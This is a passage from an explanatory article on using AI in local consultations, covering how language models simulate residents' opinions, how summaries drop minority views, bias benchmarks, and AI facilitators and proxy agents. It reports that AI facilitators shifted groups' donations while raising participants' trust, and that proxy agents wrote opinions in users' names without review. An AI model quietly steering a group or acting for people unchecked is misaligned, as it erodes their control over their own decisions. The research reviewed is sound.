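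Models still have difficulty combining identities. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models how 1,000 people with one, two or three characteristics would answer Pew's questions. They used each model's errors to infer which characteristics it had taken into account. If a model makes one typical error about Republicans and another about Black Americans, its answers for Black Republicans should contain both. But in 75% to 82% of cases, the errors for one characteristic explained a model's answers for people with two characteristics better than the errors for both did.

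Chance affects this comparison, so they calculated what it would show for a model known to use both characteristics and for one known to use only one. With errors as noisy as GPT-4o-mini's, in 40% of cases a model that used both would still appear to use only one, compared with 84% for a model that did use only one. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, tested on two of the 15 surveys, had figures of 79% and 78%. Telling models to combine both identities, or to reason step by step first, did not help. The models were especially likely to ignore race and religion, which made the most difference to people's opinions in the real surveys.

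GPT-5.5's answers were nonetheless 34% to 38% closer to the real ones than GPT-4o-mini's, so models are getting better at predicting groups even though they still don't combine characteristics. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found too much variety within groups, whereas Wang and colleagues had found too little. The difference may come from the task, because Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked for a spread of answers across 1,000 people, while Wang and colleagues asked for one person's answer at a time. A model can probably describe the disagreement within a group more easily than it can reproduce it by answering as individual members.

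### Simulating particular people

Another approach is to model each resident from what they have said about themselves. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared each twin's answers with the real person's in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means no error, the twins averaged 0.748, simulations that used only demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

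The twins were somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation with the real answers averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. They also predicted averages poorly. The researchers estimated that a whole population of twins was about as accurate as a sample of ten real people.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had more success. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict how each person had answered other questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running US study of attitudes:

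| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given people's demographics, the model predicted their answers barely better than it would have by guessing the most common answer. Interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and the consistency of people's own answers. They also roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including biased averages, too little variety and attitudes that fit together too neatly. They did not improve predictions of what people would do in economic games with real money.

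The two studies used different data and measures, so both results can be right. More than half of the questions behind Peng and colleagues' twins came from personality tests, and many of the new studies concerned unrelated matters such as luxury shopping. Park and colleagues' material was closer to the opinions they wanted to predict. For a council, five minutes of questions about the high street may be more useful than a long personality test.

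*Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. The simulated choices were less consistent with real ones on complex preference ballots than in simple majority votes. Proportional counting methods were fairer to the voters whom AI represented. A council that uses predicted rankings to choose a compromise is relying on the less consistent kind of prediction, so it has good reason to let residents rank the finalists themselves.

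### How a council could test its versions

Four tests that take little effort can catch different faults in a version, though no single test can establish that it is faithful. The example here is the version for the thirty opponents of closure.

**A version can be tested against answers the model hasn't seen.** The council sets aside ten of the thirty statements at random and has the model write from the other twenty. It then checks how many of the reasons given in the ten statements appear in the text. It can also ask the model to predict how those ten residents answered follow-up questions, such as whether they would accept closure on Sundays. The result needs a lower benchmark, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and an upper one, such as how consistently residents answer when asked twice.

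If ten of the thirty statements are held back, a reason that only one person gave has a one-in-three chance of being among them, so the version could easily leave out the man who drives his mother to the chemist. The council can avoid this by producing three trial versions, each without a different ten statements, and then writing the final version from all thirty. The trials test whether the method works for people with the same view whose words the model hasn't read. They can't show that those people would accept the final wording, and if all thirty statements came from one traders' meeting, the ones held back will have the same bias as the rest.

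**A version should match the spread of residents' reasons as well as the most common one.** A model that always argues from trade would match the most common reason among the thirty residents but leave out the 16 who gave other reasons. The council can ask the model for its main reason thirty times and count how many answers would have to change to match the residents'. For this model, 16 of the thirty would have to change, or 53%. For the published text, the council can list the residents' reasons and mark how much space each one gets.

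The council should also compare answers across questions. Some of the thirty may want wider pavements or more buses, but a model that exaggerates the divide will tend to have them oppose both. Asking the model the same questions twice will show whether its answers vary because of stable differences or just randomness. The comparison should allow for chance differences between small samples. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos split real groups in half at random, about 8% of the people in one half would have had to change their answers to match the other half. In the small groups defined by three characteristics, the figure was about 15%. Rare groups seemed the hardest to simulate until the researchers corrected for this noise. Even a correct spread of answers doesn't prove that the model has given the right opinions to the right people, as the example with car owners shows.

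Residents from all three camps rate how well each version states their own view, to check whether it fits its own camp better than the others. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked their trained models' answers against models steered to other groups. If a draft for the thirty averages 5 out of 7 with every camp, it is probably too vague. An average of 6 from the thirty and 2 from the sixty shows that the draft is distinctive. Some overlap is legitimate, though, since the ten and the sixty agree about most things.

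A caricature can pass this test, because exaggeration widens the gap between the camps' ratings. To catch it, the council can use Wang and colleagues' method and ask a few supporters of closure to write the opponents' case as they imagine it. If the model's draft is more like these imitations than the opponents' own statements, it is probably an outsider's account. The result depends on how similarity is judged. Wang and colleagues used six measures because any one of them might mislead, but a council could ask several opponents which set of statements the draft resembles more.

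**People who hold the view can rate the text blind.** In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), participants read ten people's earlier conversations and, for each person, picked which of two replies that person had written. A council can show opponents of closure a model's text next to one by a resident who shares their view, in random order and at about the same length. The raters should not include people whose statements the model used, who might recognise their own words. Including one of the supporters' imitations of the opponents' view gives the ratings a low benchmark.

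The questions put to raters matter as much as the study's design. Asking which text a person wrote tests imitation, and an accurate version can fail that test. More useful questions are which text states the rater's view better, whether they would sign it, and what they would change. With 30 raters, the margin of error is up to 18 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 raters.

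Blind approval has limits too, because good writing can win approval for a text that is more extreme or better organised than anything the group believes. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) found that raters judged political comments from a specially trained Llama 2 model more credible than real people's replies. Readers may also overlook a missing reason, which the comparison with unseen statements is better at finding. But if most of the thirty refuse to sign the version, the council should rewrite it even if it did well on the other tests, because part of being faithful to a view is that the people who hold it endorse the text.

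### Even-handed answers can both be wrong

AI developers publish tests of political bias, and a council might take a good score as evidence that a model can speak for both sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Another model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

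Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results depend somewhat on the judge. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, where the two models differed, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

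OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with roughly 500 questions, which approach 100 topics from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model scores each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, and strongly worded liberal questions produced the most bias. The test counts one-sided coverage as a fault only if the user didn't ask for it, so it is of little use for judging versions, which are one-sided on request. Anthropic's test is closer to the council's task.

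Neither test involves asking the people who hold a view whether the model has stated it correctly. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in ways "that side would recognize and support", but its published score measures balance. Suppose a model writes 150 polished words for closing the high street and 150 for keeping it open. It bases the first text on carbon emissions, when the sixty mostly want a quieter street, and leaves the chemist out of the second. Both camps would object, but the pair would probably still score very well for balance.

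Faithful versions can score poorly for balance. If the sixty submitted a detailed plan and the thirty submitted short complaints, accurate versions will differ in depth and evidence. Anthropic also records how often an answer acknowledges the opposing side, which Claude Opus 4.1 did 46% of the time. Acknowledging the other side helps someone learning about an issue, but concessions that none of the thirty made would weaken their version and misreport their view.

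An imbalance can still reveal a problem with the model, so the council can give the model the same instructions for each camp and compare the drafts for length, tone, refusals and added caveats. If one draft is weaker, an officer should check whether the weakness was already in the residents' statements.

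## How minority views disappear from summaries

Even when a council pastes thirty residents' statements into a prompt, the model can leave out some of their reasons when it writes a 150-word version or summarises the whole consultation for the public. This differs from flattening, which comes from a model's assumptions about a group, because the missing view was in the text the model received. An organiser can therefore find omissions by comparing the summary with the submissions.

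### Four failures

Suppose the ten residents who want closure with access explain that the nearest car park is too far from the chemist for people who can't walk well. A summary can misreport the consultation in four ways:

| Failure | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Residents disagreed about whether to close the high street or keep it open." |
| Dilution into vague wording | "Some residents stressed the importance of accessibility." |
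| Conclusion kept, reason dropped | "Ten residents want closure with exemptions for some drivers." |
| Undue space for a fringe view | "Residents want closure for cleaner air and so that they can hear the church bells." |

A council could respond to the diluted sentence by adding a few dropped kerbs. If it knows that the ten want exemptions but not why, it might exempt delivery vans and consider the matter settled. The last sentence gives one woman's wish to hear the bells the same weight as a concern that dozens of people share.

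Efforts to prevent the first three failures can cause the fourth. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. That may be welcome in a compromise, but in a summary it would mislead readers about how common each view is. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) cites earlier evidence that AI summaries of social media discussions can change what readers believe the majority thinks.

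### 3,000 opinions and 18 models

Zhu, Yang and colleagues built DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, to measure how well models summarise public opinion. They collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in total. Five questions asked people to take one of two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

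Five models then wrote 750 summaries, and 4,500 other people judged them. Each judge wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used most of these judgements to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model. It reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used it to score summaries by 18 models from 2024 and 2025. The average of the four scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Scores improved as the number of opinions in the prompt rose from ten to about a hundred, then levelled off. An opinion's position in the list made no consistent difference.

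To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues used the two larger collections described earlier, on tariffs and on AI, and gave the models all 1,000 opinions on a topic at once. The people who felt outnumbered and the people with unusual reasoning both scored lower on representativeness than everyone else:

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt outnumbered | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
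| People with unusual reasoning | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random groups of the same size | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

People who felt outnumbered scored lower with every model. The researchers also repeated the test for unusual reasoning on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups. It ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so choosing a different one would have done little to close it.

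Some people felt outnumbered and others gave unusual answers, but fewer than one in ten of the people in either minority belonged to both, so a remedy for one group may miss the other. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who feel outnumbered express themselves less confidently, and that models pass over unusual reasons because they focus on common patterns. One person who felt outnumbered wrote that AI offered a place to talk about trauma without judgement, but many others also described AI as a source of support. By contrast, a person with an unusual answer used AI to brew kombucha.

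### How large are the gaps?

One point on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, because the researchers stretched the scale to make room for comparisons between summaries. The largest gap on tariffs, 0.08, is about 0.6 of a rating point, and the gap of 0.02 on AI is less than a fifth of a point. On tariffs, feeling outnumbered could reduce a person's representation about as much as switching from the best of the 18 models to the worst, whose overall scores differed by 0.07.

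An average loss of 0.6 among the minority could mean that each person lost 0.6 of a point, which few would notice, or that about one in six fell from "fully represented" to "not represented" while the rest lost nothing.

Some gap is also appropriate, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions doesn't need to mention kombucha and should normally give more space to more common views. The gap for people who felt outnumbered is harder to defend, because many of them held fairly common views. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't mention minorities. The results therefore show what these models do by default.

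### Can we trust the judge?

The researchers trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, because general-purpose models' ratings matched people's poorly. Without worked examples, those models' ratings of the same summaries never correlated with people's above 0.4. DeliberationJudge reached about 0.48 overall and 0.47 on representativeness, where 1 would mean that it ranked summaries exactly as people did. The human ratings may account for part of the shortfall, since only one person made each judgement and nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

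A weak correlation doesn't by itself invalidate the group averages, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but a consistent bias would. The judge might give low scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions whatever the summary contains, and the comparison with random groups couldn't detect this. The most direct test would have been to have the people who felt outnumbered rate the summaries of their own opinions, but they never did. The evidence that models underrepresent minorities is fairly good, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

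A council shouldn't use the judge to approve its own summary, because the correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working. A question about a particular high street would be at least as unfamiliar.

### Dissent in Canada's AI consultation

Canada's government asked the public about its national AI strategy and received over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials used several language models to classify the responses, had people review the work at several stages, and used the results to write a public report. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared two summaries from the report, each six sentences long, with what people had written. One covered education and skills (2,496 usable responses), and the other covered safety and public trust (2,757).

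He gave each person a coverage score:

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of person i's response and sⱼ is the embedding of sentence j in the summary. The cosine, cos, measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical. A person's score is their similarity to the nearest sentence in the summary. Mahajan counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 16.9% of people were excluded on education and 15.3% on trust.

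Those totals mean little, because about 16% of people would fall below that line in any bell-shaped distribution, however good the summary. The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan clustered the responses by meaning and found that 88% of people in a group that distrusted technology companies and their oversight fell below the line, compared with 79% of those who criticised educational technology and none of those who wrote about workforce skills. The order of the groups stayed the same when he moved the line.

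Mahajan's results only partly support his conclusion that the summaries excluded dissent. Only 0.7% of a group sceptical about AI in education fell below the threshold, compared with 50% of a group that wanted to build trust through transparency and regulation. He also acknowledges that fair generalisation can produce a low score. If a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", the similarity falls although the point partly survives. Officials also helped to produce the report, so any exclusion can't be attributed to the models alone.

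When he read the wording more closely, he found clear cases of dilution. Of forty key phrases he could match between the submissions and the summaries, nine had become milder and one more abstract. The changes mainly affected language about urgency, opposition and risk. The education summary also left out criticism of educational technology where it conflicted with demands for workforce skills.

### Whose words are easiest to lose?

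How people write can affect whether a summary covers what they say. In Mahajan's analysis, the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower on coverage than the others (roughly a third of a standard deviation), after adjustment for other features of the text. Part of this gap could come from the measurement, because short texts may be harder to match by embedding. Assertive responses scored slightly higher.

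A team working on a tool that sorts consultation responses for the UK's transport department warned that a language model may do worse with poor English or slang, Computer Weekly reports. Another British government tool, Consult, scored 0.76 out of 1 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. This score, called F1, combines the share of the tool's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. A single overall score can't show whether the mistakes fall mainly on rare themes or on people who write less formally.

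Summaries can also lose personal experience. Goyal and colleagues asked Reddit Answers 10,000 questions, three times each. This search tool finds relevant comments on Reddit and combines them into one answer. It favoured comments that were already prominent and those in formal or directive language. It was less likely to select personal accounts, and when it rewrote them, words such as "I" and "my" became much rarer. A search tool has a different purpose from a consultation, but the same tendency in a consultation summary could turn "I drive my mother to the chemist every week" into "some people rely on cars for errands".

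### Auditing a short list of questions

Views can also disappear when there is time for only a few of the questions that people submit. In a deliberative poll, small groups propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator chooses which ones to ask. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to audit that choice.

The audit applies justified representation to questions. Suppose the hundred residents can put five questions to a traffic engineer, so every twenty people deserve one. The audit then works as follows:

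1. Estimate how much each resident values every question, from its similarity to the question that resident submitted.
2. Record how much each resident values the best question on the chosen list.
3. For each submitted question, find the largest group whose members all value it above some level, while none of them values anything on the list above that level.
4. Take the largest such group across all the questions, call its size c, and calculate α = c × k/n, where n is the number of people and k the number of questions on the list.

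A lower α is better, and a list passes if its α is below 1. If 26 residents all preferred a question about traffic in the side streets to any question on the list, α would be 26 × 5/100 = 1.3 and the list would fail. If only the ten shared a complaint, because nobody had asked where a taxi could drop them off, α would be 0.5. The list would pass without their question, so a council that wants to protect a group this small can't rely on the pass mark.

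De and colleagues audited 12 sessions from deliberations on American political reform and on AI. The moderators' lists failed in six. In one of these, α was 2.2, which means the group with a shared complaint was more than twice the size needed to deserve a question.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write a hundred lists for each session from the submitted questions. Its average score was better than the moderator's in ten sessions but still failed in three. An optimisation program selected lists from the participants' own questions, and these passed every time, with scores between 0.24 and 0.53. The best of GPT-4o's hundred lists also always passed. It scored better than the program's list in three sessions, the same in three and worse in six. The program's list and the best GPT-4o list had an advantage because the researchers chose both using the same score that the audit reports.

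A moderator may have other good reasons for choosing a question, such as clarity. The audit also infers what people want from similarities in wording, and nobody checked those inferences with the participants. "Will closure help the shops?" and "Will closure hurt the shops?" would probably have very similar embeddings, although they may come from people on opposite sides. A council could avoid this problem by asking residents to rate the proposed questions themselves. And if a small group agreed on its questions together, a view the group rejected may never have reached the audit.

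Researchers could run the same audit on a summary, using its sentences in place of the questions. Residents' ratings would matter even more in that audit, because a sentence about closure can closely resemble a resident's statement and still contradict it.

### Better prompts and separate statements

The simplest remedy is to ask for minority views explicitly. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), having a model work out how common each opinion is before it writes can improve minority coverage in larger models. Smaller models do this less reliably. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) likewise found that prompts framed around how often opinions occur made summaries fairer, especially with larger models.

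*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that prompting alone only marginally improved summaries of political viewpoints, and that training on preferred summaries improved them further. A council could still start with a prompt that asks for every position, how many people hold it and their main reasons, then check the summary.

A separate minority statement reserves space for a view that might otherwise be left out to make room for more common ones. *9. Collective decision making*, part of the British charity Involve's standards for citizens' assemblies, calls for a minority report with dissenting opinions where relevant. For the high street, the ten residents could approve a paragraph that keeps their proposal and the distance to the chemist together, along with any less common reasons. Printing "10 of 100 residents" above it would guard against the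 extra space making the view seem more common than it is. The council should still mention the proposal in the main summary, since many people will read nothing else.

### Links to what people wrote

Links let readers check a summary's claims against their sources. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, built VoicesView, which finds ten public comments on an issue from council meetings and summarises them. Each claim in the summary links to the full text of a comment and the moment in the video when the person spoke. They tested it with 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle. Before using it, 49% thought that people who comment at council meetings speak up for things that matter to them, and 62% thought so afterwards. The study measured civic attitudes, so it doesn't show that the summaries covered minority views any better.

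If a summary links to the original comments, readers can see where it has diluted a view or left out the reason for it. A resident who clicks on "the importance of accessibility" would find the comment about the chemist. But if the summary omits a view, there is no link to it. Reddit Answers quotes and links to its sources, and it still favours prominent comments.

Mahajan found the same gap. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary and 83% of those in the trust summary came from the submissions, but only 13% and 18% of the submissions' key phrases appeared in the summaries. Six sentences can't hold more than 2,000 phrases, so Mahajan goes too far in calling this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression. His figures do show that a summary can pass a check of its sources and still leave out most of what people wrote.

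An organiser has to start from the submissions to find omissions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes recording which contributions support each clause of a statement, along with tests of whether removing a contribution would change the clause. A council could use such a record to list every resident whose submission supports no clause.

### Checking each person, then asking them

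With a hundred short statements, an officer can check coverage by hand. For each resident, she marks whether the summary contains their conclusion and whether it contains their reason, then counts the results by camp:

| Camp | Conclusion and reason both present |
|---|---|
| The 60 (full closure) | 57 |
| The 30 (keep open) | 27 |
| The 10 (closure with access) | 2 |
| Everyone | 86 of 100 |

The 86% total in this invented example looks reassuring, but the summary fails eight of the ten. Separating conclusions from reasons also matters. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the European Parliament by checking whether summaries preserve politicians' arguments for and against specific policy outcomes.

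Larger consultations need software to decide which submissions an officer should read first. Mahajan's open-source tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, shows which people have low scores and how the scores change as officials revise the text. It can also produce a page where each participant can check whether the summary represents them. His study examined finished summaries, so it didn't test whether using the tool improves them. The officer should also read a random selection of high-scoring submissions, because a summary can use wording similar to a submission's and still leave out the person's reason.

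The people who hold a view are the best judges of whether a summary has kept it. Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that they should be able to contest how an AI summary represents them. Some organisers already allow this during a meeting. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that transcribes and analyses small-group conversations while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge its interpretation.

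The best evidence for correction comes from the Habermas Machine experiment, where participants ranked statements higher after they were revised to draw on participants' critiques. That experiment concerned compromises in small groups, and people's approval of a statement doesn't show that a summary is complete. Still, correction is cheap enough for a council to try. It could send each resident the sentence meant to cover their view and ask whether it states both their conclusion and their reason. The man who drives his mother to the chemist could then replace "convenience for drivers" with what he meant.

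An open invitation to comment would probably bring corrections mainly from confident people, so the council should directly contact residents whose views the summary covers poorly and offer to take corrections by phone. In a dispute, residents should have the final say on what they meant, but not on how many others agree with them or how the summary describes opposing views.

Publishing the submissions, with names and identifying details removed, also lets outsiders check the summary. In February, when the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) wrote about his country's consultation, the government had published its expert advisers' reports but not the public's responses. By April, Mahajan had downloaded the responses under an open licence and compared them with the official summaries.

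## Putting the versions before the group

Suppose the council has five versions for the high street: three different cases for full closure, one for keeping the street open, and one for closure with exemptions. The hundred residents must read and discuss them, then choose. The council has to decide how to label and order the versions, whether residents can change them, and whether an AI should take part in the discussion. Experiments with live groups have mostly tested AI that prepares people for a discussion or joins in. The evidence on labels, order and ballot options comes largely from other settings.

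### Seven minutes of questions first

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can prepare people to disagree well. They had 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three use text chat to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Everyone first read a neutral briefing. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

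A language model scored the discussions on qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected alone. Reflecting alone had no detectable effect on the discussion and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. In the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, the chatbot's gain over the video was 0.38 standard deviations. The chatbot made no clear difference in the other 88 groups.

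These gains are modest. The same model, Gemma 4, both questioned the participants and scored their discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style that its own questions had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against a second model and, for 108 messages, against human judgement, and report that the scores were reliable.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people towards one side. Over the whole session, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot and 0.79 with the video, and the direction of the changes was similar. People who used the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the discussion began.

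A council could ask residents the same questions before they read the versions. Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot to stay neutral and ask questions, and they warn that the results don't apply to ordinary chatbots, which are built to give answers. Everyone in a group also prepared the same way, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if only some residents prepare this way.

### A facilitator that people liked

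In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported two studies of AI facilitators in live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately proposed a split between three of the charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, then privately gave a final one.

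The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected a problem (such as agreement without reasons), and one with no facilitator.

The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus. The median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. Groups that agreed also had more influence over the donations, so everyone had a reason to compromise. The estimated effects were positive, so a small benefit remains possible. A town divided over its high street might have more to gain.

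Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues found no sign of this in the transcripts. Groups sent an average of 14 messages per round with either of the second study's facilitators and 15 without one, and the messages were no more evenly spread among members when there was a facilitator.

The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that looked for problems, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised. The researchers suspect from the transcripts that the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the shift itself. Participants reported more trust in the process when they had a facilitator, which makes this influence harder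 to notice.

The same thing could happen on the high street if one resident suggests closing it from six in the morning until midnight and the AI's summary opens with those hours. The group may then start bargaining from there. A council shouldn't treat high satisfaction as evidence that a facilitator was fair. The studies had no human facilitators for comparison, so they don't show whether a person would have done better.

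### Speaking for people who aren't there

A table of five residents may include none of the ten who want closure with access. An AI could raise their concerns. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested this in discussions of Dutch climate policy. They used a national survey of over 12,000 people to build personas typical of people with different views. The chat paused for half a minute after every two and a half minutes of discussion. In one condition, the AI then introduced a persona whose view was missing and argued for that view with evidence from a prepared collection of documents. In the other, the AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

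When the AI supplied missing views, fewer people moved further in the direction their group already leaned. More people kept their original position, and the number who moved the other way did not differ significantly. The AI that looked for common ground appeared to strengthen the group's initial tendency.

The experiment had only 16 participants, all students on one master's course, in four groups. It also had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether either approach is better than letting people deliberate without it. Xia and colleagues point out that earlier devil's advocate systems were mostly meant to help groups find a correct answer, which a dispute about values doesn't have.

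*EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes over data centres, gives two AI personas the same evidence. The second persona responds to the first, and the system presents their exchange in a table. The evaluation measures whether the two positions stay distinct and whether the rebuttals are grounded.

For the high street, the council can have someone read out the ten's approved version at every table where none of them is present, and ask the table to respond. This has the same purpose as Xia and colleagues' method, but the council doesn't need to invent a persona or attribute words to the ten that they haven't approved.

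### Simulated focus groups

A council might also want to improve its drafts before residents see them. Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025), in *Plurals*, built software in which several AI personas comment on a task and a model combines what they write. Many of the personas come from a large US election survey. In three experiments, people chose between a text produced with a simulated focus group and one that a model had written directly:

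| Text | Real audience | Choices made | Focus group's text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a solar panel company | 20 conservatives | 300 | 88% |
| Description of a charter school | 20 liberal parents | 300 | 69% |
| Proposal for a homeless shelter nearby | 20 liberals | 200 | 66% |

Overall, people chose the focus group's text 75% of the time. The solar panel test suggests why. When the researchers simply asked a model to appeal to conservatives, it produced clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. Simulated conservatives asked what they wanted from a solar panel company mostly gave practical answers.

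Only 60 people made the 800 choices, and the significance tests treated every choice as independent, so the evidence is weaker than 800 independent choices would provide. In the second and third experiments, the focus group criticised a first draft and a model then revised it, while the competing text was not revised. Some of the advantage may have come from this extra round of criticism and revision.

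These experiments also measured appeal, which differs from fidelity because a text could attract the thirty opponents of closure with promises that none of them asked for. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their software could be used for harmful persuasion, and say that human focus groups would be more useful if money and recruitment were no obstacle. A council could reasonably use simulated residents to look for objections to a compromise, then check the revised text with real residents.

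### Sending an AI in your place

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. Each user has an agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and can then join discussions without asking each time. The agent writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed consensus statements and can add one of its own. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winner from these rankings. When someone adds a statement, the website places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider, so there is always a current result.

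By May 2026, the website had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with an average similarity within a deliberation of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (1 would mean identical in meaning). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

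Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and similarity only roughly indicates whether an agent has misrepresented someone. Still, the pattern is consistent with models' tendency to fall back on their own assumptions.

Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects what it writes in future but not its earlier contributions.

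An agent could help a resident who can't attend, for instance by drafting her comments on the five versions. The council shouldn't count the agent's ranking as her vote unless she has seen and approved it.

### Labels, numbers and order

Residents who see a "majority" label learn what most people think before they have judged the text. Xia and colleagues cite research on like-minded groups in which people shift towards the position they believe is dominant, partly to be accepted. In their own experiment, participants' answers suggested that hearing new arguments mattered more than this social pressure. Neither the cited research nor the experiment tested labels on a slate, but the possible influence is a good reason to name each version after its proposal, such as "Close the street, with exemptions".

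Hiding the numbers would bring back the false impression of equal support. The council can avoid both problems by collecting private ratings of every version first, then printing the level of support beside each one before the discussion and final vote. It should also explain that a figure such as "sixty of 100 residents want full closure" measures support for a position, and that some of those sixty may dislike all three texts that argue for it.

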